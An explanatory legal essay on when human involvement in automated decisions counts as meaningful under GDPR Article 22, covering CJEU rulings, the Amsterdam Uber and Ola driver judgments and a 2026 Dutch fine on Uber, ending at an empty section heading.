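# Nominal and meaningful human involvement under the law on automated decisions

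## What Article 22 of the GDPR restricts, and why a human signature matters

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on handling personal data, applies to both companies and public bodies. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes about people, such as whether a bank lends to them, an employer shortlists them or a public office pays them a benefit. It covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing", so an organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a person in the decision. The difficulty is determining how much involvement is enough. A clerk who studies the file and can overrule the software is plainly involved, but one who presses "confirm" four hundred times a day may not be, even if that clerk signs the decision letter. Lawyers call human involvement meaningful when the person considers the case and has the authority and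 competence to change the outcome, and token when the human step exists in form but has no real influence.

### The three conditions

Article 22(1) of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) gives a person the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The UK has since replaced its own version of the article, and the European Commission has proposed changing the EU's. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts, held that Article 22(1), though worded as a right, is a prohibition in principle. An organisation can therefore breach it even if nobody has invoked it. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide*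 (2023), the case was the Court's first opportunity to interpret the article. The Court divided it into three conditions, all of which must hold.

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, but the CJEU read it broadly, relying on recital 71 in the regulation's preamble. That recital gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. Even a credit score can be a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

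The decision must also rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA offers little guidance on this condition because the German court's question already presupposed an automated score. The CJEU dealt with the condition in a single paragraph and did not need to ask how much human work would have made a difference. The condition does not require profiling, meaning the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their reliability or economic situation. The Article 29 Data Protection Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which lawyers usually cite as WP251, give the example of a speeding fine based on camera evidence alone, which is an automated decision made without profiling the driver. Conversely, profiling can occur without a solely automated decision, as when a bank consults a borrower's credit score but leaves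 the mortgage decision to its staff.

Finally, the effect must be serious. Cancelling a contract, denying a housing benefit or refusing entry to a country changes someone's legal position. The Working Party listed decisions on credit, health care, jobs and university places as having "similarly significant" effects, while most targeted advertising falls below that threshold. According to *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a commentary for German practice, the prevailing view is that a refusal to contract changes nobody's legal position, so an applicant who is refused a loan has to show a significant effect instead. That should rarely be hard, since recital 71 names online credit refusals as an example. According to the same commentary, it is doubtful that automated pre-selection of job applicants normally reaches the threshold. This is hard to reconcile with the recital's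 other example, e-recruiting without human intervention, and with the Working Party's treatment of automated sifting of applications as needing an exception.

### Exceptions, safeguards and the right to an explanation

Article 22(2) lifts the prohibition if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. The Working Party considered that a decision is not necessary for a contract if the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, and answers for it) could reach the same goal by effective and less intrusive means. It accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need software to produce a shortlist. Recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which the law may authorise such decisions. Article 22(4)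 sets tighter limits on the use of sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin, and the rest of the GDPR still applies under every exception.

Each exception requires safeguards. If the controller relies on contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. If it relies on a statute, the statute must contain suitable safeguards, and the CJEU held that these include the same three.

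These safeguards are of little use to somebody who does not know how the software reached its result. Articles 13 and 14 therefore oblige the controller to disclose automated decision-making in advance, and Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The CJEU interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment found her credit standing too low. When she asked why, the company behind the assessment claimed trade secrecy. The Court found "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both the mechanism and its result in her case. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every computational step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible, but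 telling her how far different data would have changed the result might satisfy it. The Court said that, for solely automated decisions, the main purpose of the right is to help people use their Article 22(3) rights to comment on the decision and contest it.

The right's reach beyond Article 22 is less certain. The European Union's legislators required the information "at least in those cases", which allows for other cases too. But the Working Party described providing it in other cases as good practice, and the Austrian judgment concerned a solely automated decision. A person whose case falls outside Article 22 therefore has no secure claim to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h).

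### A human before the decision, or after it

Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, distinguishes human review before the final decision from review afterwards, and the two have different legal results. If someone is meaningfully involved beforehand, the decision is not solely automated, so one of the three conditions is not met and Article 22 does not apply. When review comes afterwards, software has already made the decision under one of the exceptions, and the person affected can demand human intervention as a safeguard. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), makes the same distinction in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft about human involvement before the decision.

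The Working Party asked for much the same qualities in a reviewer who acts before the decision and one who steps in afterwards: the authority and competence to change the decision, and attention to the relevant data. But after the decision, the person affected also has a right to be heard, and the reviewer must consider whatever they add. Article 22 does not oblige the earlier reviewer to contact anyone. Even if that reviewer works honestly and carefully from the controller's file, the person may never get the chance to point out errors in it.

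### The test against token involvement

The GDPR does not define human involvement, and the usual reference is a short passage in WP251. The Working Party warned that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Whoever carries it out should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The controller should also record how much human involvement there is, and at what stage, in its data protection impact assessment, a risk analysis under the GDPR.

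Each of these elements addresses a different failing. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish authority (AEPD), illustrates a lack of authority with a prison officer who receives an algorithm's prediction that an inmate will reoffend. The officer cannot change the prediction or the parole decision that a judge bases on it. An employee may have the authority to overrule a score but lack the competence to know what would justify doing so. Someone who sees only the score, without the file behind it, has little basis for questioning it. The Working Party's example of a decision outside Article 22 is one in which a human reviews an automated recommendation and "takes account of other factors".

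The passage does not specify a minimum time per case, whether rereading the software's own inputs is enough, or how often a reviewer should disagree with the software. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* sensibly treats a high rate of agreement as an indication of rubber-stamping but not proof, since what counts is whether a substantive review took place. In 2025 the AP wrote that nobody had yet fully defined what makes intervention meaningful, and regulators have since tried to fill in the detail.

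WP251 is also guidance, not binding law, so a court may depart from it. The Working Party, an advisory body of the EU's national data protection authorities, which enforce the GDPR, adopted the guidelines in October 2017 and revised them in February 2018. Its successor, the European Data Protection Board, endorsed them that May. The guidelines are influential in practice. The AEPD quotes the passage on involvement in full as its starting point, and the CJEU drew on other parts in the Austrian case. Those parts concerned what a controller must explain, so the Court's use of them does not amount to approval of the test for token involvement.

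Human involvement can become token even when nobody set out to fabricate it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. A reviewer with this bias may have full power to disagree and still approve one output after another, so the decisions are in effect automated.

### One loan refusal in three versions

In an invented case, Ana applies online for a loan of €8,000. The bank's own model gives her 46 points out of 100, and the cut-off is 50. Most of the missing points are due to an unpaid phone bill that in fact belongs to the previous tenant of her flat. The bank refuses the loan.

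With no human, the model sends the refusal within seconds. With a human who signs, an employee who cannot open the file sees Ana's name, her score and a recommended refusal, and confirms it. With a human who reviews, a loan officer with the power to lend despite the score reads the application and the payslips, and declines because Ana's job ends in four months. The table assumes that the bank relies on the contract exception for any solely automated refusal.

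| Ana's position under the GDPR | No human | A human who signs | A human who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal unlawful if the exception fails | Yes | Yes | No, Article 22 does not apply |
| Human intervention, a hearing and a challenge under Article 22(3) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explanation under Article 15(1)(h) | Yes | Yes | No secure claim |
| Copy of her data and correction of errors | Yes | Yes | Yes |

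The employee's signature therefore leaves Ana's legal rights unchanged but makes them much harder to use. If no human took part, the bank has to tell her that software made the decision. She can then ask which data counted against her, learn that it was the phone bill, and put the matter to an employee who must consider it. If somebody signed, the bank will probably present the refusal as its lending team's decision and answer her request by denying that it makes automated decisions at all. She would then have to establish what happened on the employee's screen before she could use her rights.

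The loan officer did a real review but may still have missed the phone bill. Ana can find the error by requesting a copy of her data, but only if she thinks to do so. She may also have a claim under the EU's AI Act, whose right to an explanation for high-risk systems applies even when a decision is not solely automated.

### The incentive to add a nominal human

If a signature passes for human involvement, the ban, the safeguards and the right to an explanation all cease to apply to the bank's decision. There is no intermediate category in which a little involvement removes only some of them. A proper review of Ana's file might take a loan officer half an hour and a signature takes a few seconds, but the bank gets the same legal benefit from either as long as nobody examines the process.

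The Working Party expressly allowed a controller to increase human intervention when no exception applies, provided the increase is significant enough that the process is no longer fully automated. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a controller has met this condition. Levitina points out that a controller may take the narrow view that any human step puts the decision outside Article 22, and so say nothing about automation, which makes breaches practically impossible to detect. She calls the wider risk "compliance washing", where organisations attend to formal compliance more than to the people it should protect. Ana needs the explanation to show that the signature was token, but the bank has to give her one only if the signature was token.

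A controller's claim of human involvement can be checked, but only if somebody opens an inquiry. The GDPR requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, and a data protection authority can order them to hand over the information it needs for an investigation, including any record of what their reviewers do. Levitina would go further and require controllers to tell people about automation in every case, including how much a human was involved. This would remove the advantage controllers gain from staying silent, but a signature that nobody challenged would still free them from the ban and the safeguards.

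## The Uber and Ola driver judgments in Amsterdam, 2021 to 2023

Between 2020 and 2023, several groups of drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola in Amsterdam under the GDPR. The most important case on human involvement concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed each account first, and in March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this as meaningful human involvement. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers. Uber's description of its process had barely changed, but the appeal judges expected the company to show what its staff had done in each case.

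### Who sued, and why in Amsterdam

The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), a British trade union, supported the drivers together with Worker Info Exchange, which helps platform workers obtain their data. James Farrar and Yaseen Aslam led the action, according to UK Human Rights Blog (2021). In February 2021 they had won a case in the UK Supreme Court, which held that Uber's drivers are workers entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday.

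Most of the claimants drove in Britain and one in Portugal, but they could sue in the Netherlands because the GDPR allows people to sue a controller in a member state where it has an establishment. Both companies controlled their drivers' data from the Netherlands, as the union ADCU explained in *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory*. Van Helden (2021), in *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*, notes that the drivers addressed their requests to the Dutch company Uber B.V., and not to Uber's London company, because Uber B.V. owns the Uber app.

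The district court decided three cases on 11 March 2021. In two of them, one against Uber and one against Ola, drivers sought copies of their personal data and information about the automated decisions that affected them. They wanted to use this material to prove that they had an employment relationship with the companies. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that the amount of control a company exercises through algorithms is evidence of such a relationship. Uber objected that the drivers were abusing the GDPR, but the court rejected this outright, as Pitane Blue reported. The academic chapter *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* treats the litigation as a prime example of workers using data rights unconventionally.

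In the remaining case, four drivers, three British and one Portuguese, sued Uber in October 2020, saying that its algorithm had dismissed them and that European law required a human to intervene before such an important decision. Uber replied that it had deactivated the drivers "only" after "manual reviews by our specialist team" (The Next Web, 2020). The drivers also asked, under Article 15 of the GDPR, for the logic behind the decision.

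### The review as Uber described it

Uber accused the drivers of two kinds of fraud. One was posing as both passenger and driver to collect cancellation fees. The other was manipulating the app to see which rides paid more before accepting one, which Uber forbids because it lets drivers pick the best fares.

Uber used software to detect possible fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the appeal by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, the software was called ERAF and applied dozens of rules to find different types of fraud. One pattern Uber mentioned was a driver repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time. When the software found something suspicious, it sent a signal to Uber's operational risk team in Kraków, Poland. Staff there investigated under internal protocols, using their own knowledge and experience. The protocols required them to look at facts and circumstances beyond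 the software's information to confirm fraud or rule it out. Uber deactivated an account only if two members of the team agreed.

On paper, this process largely meets the Working Party's test of authority, competence and attention to all the relevant data. Either employee could prevent a deactivation by disagreeing, and both had to consider more than the software's output. The district court concluded that Uber had made its decisions after "meaningful human intervention" and that Article 22 therefore did not apply.

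The court reached this conclusion without examining any of the reviews closely. In Dutch civil procedure, a judge treats one party's statement as proven if the other does not contest it. According to Gellert and colleagues, the drivers did not contest Uber's explanation of how the risk team worked, so the court accepted it. The court also rejected the drivers' claim to information about the software's logic, because it limited that right to solely automated decisions.

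Gellert and colleagues called this part of the litigation "clear-cut" because a whole team took the decisions. That follows only if the team worked as Uber said it did. The four drivers could not easily challenge Uber's account, since they had never seen the protocols or the record of what anyone in Kraków had looked at. Ana is in a similar position when the bank tells her that its lending team refused the loan. The unions complained afterwards that the court had put too heavy a burden of proof on drivers.

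Two of the four drivers won a court order requiring Uber to show them the personal data behind their deactivation. WageIndicator's case summary *March 2021* records that Uber had not told them what fraudulent behaviour had led to the deactivation, so they could not check which data Uber had used. The order rested on the ordinary right of access, so the drivers could look for factual mistakes, but Uber did not have to explain how the software had turned that data into a suspicion of fraud.

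### The default judgment of April 2021

On 14 April 2021 the same court reached the opposite result in the case of six other drivers, five British and one Dutch, who also said that Uber had dismissed them by algorithm on false accusations of fraud. According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021), the court found in a short judgment that the dismissals could be regarded as solely automated decisions under Article 22(1). It ordered Uber to restore the accounts within a week and to pay €3,536.89 in costs.

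Uber had not appeared in court. It said it had learned of the case only the week before the news came out, and complained that the default judgment was "automatic and not considered", according to IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*. A Dutch court ordinarily grants an undefended claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded, so Uber's complaint had some merit. The union called the ruling the first to overturn an automated decision to dismiss workers. The ruling is weak authority on what counts as meaningful human involvement, because nobody told the judge about the Kraków review.

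The March and April rulings show how much depended on procedure. In March, the court treated Uber's deactivations as human decisions after the drivers did not contest Uber's account. Within five weeks, the same court treated deactivations as solely automated after Uber did not contest the drivers' account.

A deactivation could also affect a driver's licence, because Uber routinely told Transport for London, which licenses the city's private-hire drivers, when it dismissed somebody. After one such notice, the regulator revoked a driver's licence, and a London magistrates' court ordered it to give the licence back. ADCU's *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate ‘robo-fired’ drivers* reported that order together with the Amsterdam judgment.

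### Why the Court of Appeal rejected the review

The four drivers from the March case appealed. The Court of Appeal first found that deactivation affected them significantly, because they could no longer work through the app, and that Uber's termination of its agreement with each of them was a legal effect. Both findings satisfied Article 22's requirement of a serious effect.

*Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes how the judges then assessed what the software did. They reasoned that Uber's own example of repeated cancellations showed it was profiling drivers to judge their reliability and behaviour. Uber had also told users in its privacy statement that it made automated decisions when it deactivated people for fraud, which did not help its defence. The deactivation messages mentioned no concrete conduct, although one would expect someone who had investigated a file and confirmed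 fraud to be able to say what the driver had done.

Uber maintained that one or more members of its risk team had manually investigated each signal the software raised. The court found that Uber had not shown this was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had not explained how the staff's work had influenced the decisions about these three drivers. The court also lacked information about the employees' qualifications and level of knowledge, so it could not tell whether they were competent to question the software.

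There was also no sign that Uber had contacted the three drivers or given them a chance to respond. Under Uber's process, a driver could supposedly receive a warning and a temporary block, then speak to the risk team before it decided on permanent deactivation. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, however, the court had no examples or figures of cases in which that had happened. If Uber regularly spoke to drivers before dismissing them, it should have been able to produce some easily.

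Biber adds that the court took the team's location in Kraków into account. It is unclear how much weight the court gave this, and it should not have been much. An employee in Poland can read a British driver's trip records as carefully as one in London. Distance matters more if it makes a conversation with the driver less likely, but the court counted the lack of contact against Uber separately.

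The court reached a different result for the fourth driver. Uber's message to this driver had described the behaviour that led to the deactivation. Uber also said it had held a personal interview with the driver beforehand, and nobody disputed this. The court considered it sufficiently plausible that a human had actually intervened, so the decision was not solely automated.

The Court of Appeal seems to have treated contact with the driver as evidence that a review had taken place, not as a requirement in itself. Contact is useful evidence because the driver knows whether an interview happened, so the company cannot simply invent one, and an employee who conducts an interview has to know what the accusation is. BDK Advokati probably goes too far in concluding from the judgment that people must have a real opportunity to put their view before an organisation makes an automated decision.

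Still, an interview is not conclusive, because the involvement is token if the employee who listens to the driver has no power to depart from the software's result. The court did not have to deal with that possibility, because it had an undisputed interview and a specific accusation on one side and almost nothing on the other. Its judgment is good authority that undocumented review can fail, but it offers less help with a company that holds short, standard interviews and keeps records of them.

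### Who had to prove what

On appeal, the court found that Uber had failed to show that the reviews were more than a symbolic act. Several accounts state this finding more strongly. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) says that the court found the reviews to be only a symbolic act, and the union has described them as "nothing more than" one. The Kraków staff may have examined all three files with care, but Uber lost because it gave the judges too little evidence that they had.

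The two judgments differed mainly in the proof they required. The district court accepted a general description of Uber's process as proof of what had happened in four individual cases, because the drivers had not contradicted it. The Court of Appeal wanted Uber to connect the description to the individual cases. For the three drivers, Uber cited a rule that two people must agree, but it did not explain what those two people had considered or why they agreed.

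Whether this shifts the burden of proof is open to argument. Under Article 150 of the Dutch Code of Civil Procedure, a party that relies on facts normally has to prove them. The drivers relied on the claim that their deactivations were solely automated, so one might have expected them to prove it. In lecture slides published in November 2023, Zwenneblog (2023), by a Leiden law professor, raises the question of whether the judgment partly reversed the burden. The slides also cover a foundation's claim against Facebook, in which the district court found the foundation's statements too general to show that two Facebook companies were jointly responsible for processing data. Claimants often have this problem when they have to describe a company's inner workings.

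On another reading, the court did not reverse the burden of proof. The drivers made a plausible case from Uber's privacy statement and its vague messages, and Uber then had to answer with something equally concrete. Its answer was not detailed enough to count as a proper denial, so the court could accept the drivers' version without further proof. BDK Advokati's account fits this reading fairly well, since it repeatedly describes Uber as failing to dispute or explain things sufficiently. The controller's duty to demonstrate compliance also supports this reading.

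Under either reading, a company in Uber's position must be able to reconstruct individual reviews, possibly years later. The drivers need only enough evidence to make the claim of automation credible, and they can get it from documents the company has already sent them. This makes Ana's problem in the loan example less severe, but the drivers still had to go to court, lose, and appeal before anybody asked Uber for details.

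The fourth driver's case shows a remaining weakness in the approach. The court of appeal relied on an undisputed statement by Uber, as the district court had for all four drivers. This statement, however, concerned an event in which the driver had taken part, so he or she could have denied it if it were false. None of the drivers could say what two employees had done at a screen in Kraków.

### Ride matching, prices and Ola's deductions

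In the other two cases, the parties argued mostly about how seriously the software affected drivers. The companies could not plausibly claim that an employee approves each match between a driver and a passenger, so they had to argue that Article 22 did not cover these decisions because their effect was not significant.

Uber's matching system groups the nearest drivers and passengers into a batch and works out the best pairings. Van Helden lists the data that Uber said it used, including location, direction of travel, traffic and expected time of arrival at the pick-up point. The system also takes account of drivers' preferences, and it stops pairing a driver with a passenger who has given that driver one star out of five. The district court accepted that the matching had some influence on a driver's work, but thought it too small to be significant. It said the drivers had not adequately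 explained why the effect was greater.

The Ola drivers made the same kind of argument and partly won. They asked about Ola's "earning profile", its "fraud probability score" and its system for allocating rides. The district court did not consider that these had significant effects. Eurofound's *District Court of Amsterdam Ola does not need to provide further information* (2021) reports that Ola nevertheless had to disclose the data used to create the profile and the score. As with Uber's two deactivated drivers, the ordinary right of access gave the Ola drivers their data but no explanation of the logic.

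The court treated Ola's automatic deductions differently. When Ola's computers classified a ride as invalid, they imposed a financial penalty on the driver. The court considered this significant because it affected what the driver was entitled to under the agreement with Ola. No human took part, so the decision was solely automated. Ola therefore had to disclose the main criteria and the role each played, so that drivers could understand the decision and check that their data had been processed correctly and lawfully. Gellert and colleagues believed this was the first time a court in Europe had recognised a right to such an explanation under the GDPR. They added that Ola would probably have to let drivers ask a human to reconsider a deduction.

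The Court of Appeal went considerably further in April 2023. According to Biber, the processes on the two platforms that the court treated as automated decisions included ride assignment, price calculation, driver ratings, fraud probability scores and deactivation. The table shows how the main findings changed. The final column gives each appeal judgment's case number without the prefix ECLI:NL:GHAMS:2023.

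| Case | District court, March 2021 | Court of Appeal, April 2023 | Appeal number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, deactivation | Human involvement was meaningful for all four drivers | Solely automated for three drivers, but not for the one Uber interviewed | 793 |
| Uber, access to data | Ride matching had no significant effect | Ride matching and pricing were automated decisions | 796 |
| Ola, access to data | Only the automatic deductions were covered | Ride allocation and fraud scores were covered too | 804 |

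WageIndicator's case summaries swap case numbers 793 and 796. Its entry on the deactivation appeal also wrongly reports that the Court of Appeal found meaningful human intervention in all the cases. That was the district court's conclusion, which the Court of Appeal overturned, as Biber's chapter and the barristers' chambers Fountain Court both make clear.

The judgments did not have to work out what the wider reading of "significant effect" means for human involvement. If matching a driver with a passenger is an Article 22 decision, a company that relies on the contract exception must also offer human intervention. A person could hardly reconsider each match while a passenger waits. More realistically, a driver could ask someone to investigate a pattern, such as several weeks of unusually poor rides, and correct its cause.

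### The right to an explanation, and Metikoš's criticism

Because the three deactivated drivers won on Article 22, Uber owed them an explanation. The Court of Appeal required information about the factors behind the decision and their respective weight "at an aggregate level". In the Ola case, it said the information must be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for the decision.

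Both companies said the information was a trade secret, and Uber warned that drivers could use it to get around its fraud checks. The court was willing to protect some details but found that withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate. The companies could give a partial explanation without revealing their secrets. The CJEU took a similar view in part of its decision on the Austrian phone contract two years later.

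Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), calls the rulings a partial victory. He welcomes the requirement of an actual explanation but objects that the court gave the right to one only to people subject to a solely automated decision, despite the words "at least in those cases" in Article 15(1)(h).

The court gave three arguments for its narrow reading, and Metikoš answers each of them. The court acknowledged that the Dutch text, read literally, could cover decisions that are only partly automated, but it preferred the English and French versions, which it considered narrower. Metikoš replies that the English and French versions allow an equally broad reading, since the phrase "those cases" may refer to automated decision-making in general.

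The court next reasoned that the provision's reference to Article 22(1) and (4) could not serve merely to explain the word "profiling", since Article 22(4) does not mention profiling. Metikoš points out that the title of Article 22, which covers every paragraph, does mention it. Article 22(4) does not expressly mention solely automated decisions either, so the same reasoning would undermine the court's own interpretation.

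Finally, the court relied on the Working Party's guidelines, which say that people have the right when a decision is solely automated. Metikoš observes that the guidelines do not expressly exclude it in other cases. He also cites a 2020 decision of the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered an explanation even though the decision was not solely automated.

He concedes that the provision is badly drafted and that the court's view is understandable. On the wording alone, neither reading seems clearly better. His practical argument is stronger. Even when a human makes the final decision, an algorithm can play a crucial part in it, and the person affected then has just as much reason to want an explanation. When he wrote, the draft AI Act did not yet include a right to an explanation for high-risk systems.

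The fourth driver's case supports his argument. Uber interviewed this driver, and the court accepted that a human had made the decision. The same software had raised the suspicion, yet the driver had no right to learn how it worked. The court held that it had not been shown that Uber was wrong to refuse the request. A driver who had a fair hearing may need the explanation less, particularly if the company has named the conduct it objects to. But if the software's signal was wrong and the interviewer trusted it, the driver would have good reason to ask what produced it.

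### The €584,000 in penalty payments

The drivers went back to the district court, which ruled on 5 October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply with the order to explain in the case of two of them, one from the UK and one from Portugal. Dutch courts can attach a periodic penalty to an order, which the losing party owes the other side for as long as it does not comply. Uber's penalty was €4,000 a day and had reached €584,000, or 146 days' worth. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by ADCU on the claimants' side, gives the most detailed account and quotes from the ruling.

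By that account, Uber responded to the order with more information about its human review but nothing useful about the profiling, the factors the software considered or the logic it applied. Uber also argued again that the decisions had not been automated. Judge R.A. Dudok van Heel rejected this as an attempt to reopen a question the Court of Appeal had settled. Uber continued to say publicly that specially trained staff had reviewed the flagged accounts.

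Uber's response explained its employees' work, which was consistent with its view that they had made the decision. But the Court of Appeal had found no meaningful human involvement in the decision, so the drivers were entitled to an explanation of how the software had reached it, and more detail about the staff could not replace that. A company that relies on a token review may therefore have to disclose the system it hoped to keep private.

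The judge considered the failure serious and thought it possible that Uber was "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to avoid giving insight into its business model. Uber asked her to suspend or cap the penalties, but she refused because she expected high, uncapped payments to give it enough incentive to comply. For a company of Uber's size, €4,000 a day is modest, and five months of it had not made it comply. The Dutch regulator later fined Uber nearly €825 million over automated decisions, according to *Automated decisions* by the French authority CNIL. The foundation WIE International has since brought a collective claim on behalf of drivers in several countries.

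## The 2026 Uber fine and the Platform Work Directive

On 17 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the AP, fined Uber €824,990,000 because software had blocked drivers' accounts without any human involvement. It announced the decision on 21 August. Only one GDPR fine has been larger, the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Uber has appealed. Separately, the EU's Platform Work Directive requires a human to take any decision to block a platform worker's account. Member states had to put the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

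### Three kinds of automated block

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the CNIL on behalf of 171 Uber drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021. The AP took over because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, and under the GDPR the authority of that country leads the investigation. The AP had already fined Uber twice over the same complaint: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data outside the EU. The AP decided on the automated blocks last, six years after the first complaint.

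Uber's software tracked how people drove and what customers thought of them. It flagged drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate the fare or accepting trips they did not intend to complete. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from October 2026, describes three kinds of automatic blocks between 2018 and 2022. The table lists these blocks with Uber's answers, along with the permanent fraud deactivations that the Amsterdam courts had ruled on.

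| Type of block | What the AP found | What Uber replied |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, for suspected fraud | Software decided alone | These blocks were usually brief |
| Temporary, for low ratings | Software decided alone | No separate reply reported |
| Permanent, for persistently low ratings | Software decided alone | It never automated permanent deactivation |
| Permanent, for suspected fraud | No published finding | A human always reviewed these |

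The AP and the Amsterdam courts therefore looked at different stages of Uber's process. The courts asked whether the team in Kraków had really examined a driver's case before Uber permanently closed the account. The AP objected to the earlier suspension, when a driver under suspicion lost access before anyone had looked at the file. An employee who later studies the file carefully may reach a sound decision about permanent deactivation, but by then the driver has lost income because of a decision that software made alone.

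Uber said the fraud blocks were usually brief, which could matter to whether their effect was significant enough for Article 22. The Working Party's guidelines treat a prolonged or permanent impact as one sign of such an effect. A twenty-minute block at a quiet time might not qualify. But "usually" implies that some blocks lasted longer, and the CNIL stressed that a driver with a blocked account cannot take rides or earn anything through Uber.

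The AP separately found, under Article 13 of the GDPR, that Uber had not told drivers enough about its automated decisions. Uber's privacy statement had acknowledged such decisions in fraud cases, but Article 13 also requires meaningful information about their logic and likely consequences.

### No human at all

The AP wrote, "There was no human assessment here" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *When the Algorithm Fires You*). The CNIL refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". On these findings, there was no reviewer, so the AP did not have to ask whether one had enough authority, time or information.

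This makes the fine a weaker precedent than its size suggests. It confirms that losing access to a platform is serious enough for Article 22, and that a later review does not excuse an automatic block. It does not indicate how much a human must do. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) quotes Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, as saying the decisions "should have been looked at first by a human being". A company might take that as advice to have an employee glance at each flag before the block takes effect. The Court of Appeal's 2023 judgment is a better guide, since Uber lost that case despite its two-person rule.

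The burden of proof also differs from that in the drivers' lawsuit, because a fine is a punishment and the AP has to prove the infringement. This should be fairly easy for the temporary blocks if Uber's systems record when the software raised a flag and when the account closed. It is harder for the permanent blocks for low ratings, because Uber denies that software ever made those decisions alone.

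### How the AP set the amount

The AP calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's 2025 turnover, which PPC Land puts at about €44.5 billion. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of turnover for breaches of this kind, or roughly €1.78 billion for Uber, so the fine was a little under half the maximum.

The GDPR bases the maximum fine on turnover in the financial year before the decision, so Uber's 2025 turnover was used even though the conduct ended in 2022. Because Uber grew considerably while the case was pending, the long procedure raised the maximum fine.

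The AP did not divide the fine between the automated blocks and the lack of information. When the AP announced the fine, neither it nor Uber had published the full decision, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Without the full text, outsiders cannot check how the AP weighed the factors the GDPR requires it to consider, including how long the infringement lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company had broken the rules before. They also cannot tell whether Uber relied on the contract exception or, if it did, why the AP rejected that argument.

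### Uber's reply and the appeal

Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that only a small number of drivers were affected. Sterling reports that, according to Uber, it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low customer ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year of the period from 2018 to 2022 and leaves out everyone whom the software blocked on suspicion of fraud. If those 126 were the only drivers affected, the fine would be about €6.5 million each, which would be very hard to defend. The AP has not published a total, and the court will need one to judge whether the fine is proportionate.

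The dispute about permanent deactivation is factual. Sterling reports Uber as saying that it had never automated such decisions. In *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, Gore-Langton (2026) instead reports Uber as saying that it "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently by software alone, which would imply that it once did. This difference is weak evidence that Uber changed its practice, because Gore-Langton's article takes its direct quotation from Reuters, and "no longer" may be a loose paraphrase rather than an admission. The article also dates the events to 2020–2022, whereas the AP gives 2018–2022.

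*Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (ABC News, 2026) quotes a statement in which Uber said the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". The AP agrees that the violations have stopped, which may help Uber argue for a lower fine but does not make the earlier blocks lawful. Uber also pointed to its human reviews and to drivers' chance to appeal. Paganini rightly notes that it matters whether these protections existed during the period the fine covers. Even if they did, a driver who appeals against a block has already been subject to it.

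On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board recorded that Uber had appealed and that there was no final judicial decision. A final decision is unlikely soon, as Uber is still contesting its fines from 2023 and 2024. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found companies had overturned or were challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

### The collective claim over pay and ride allocation

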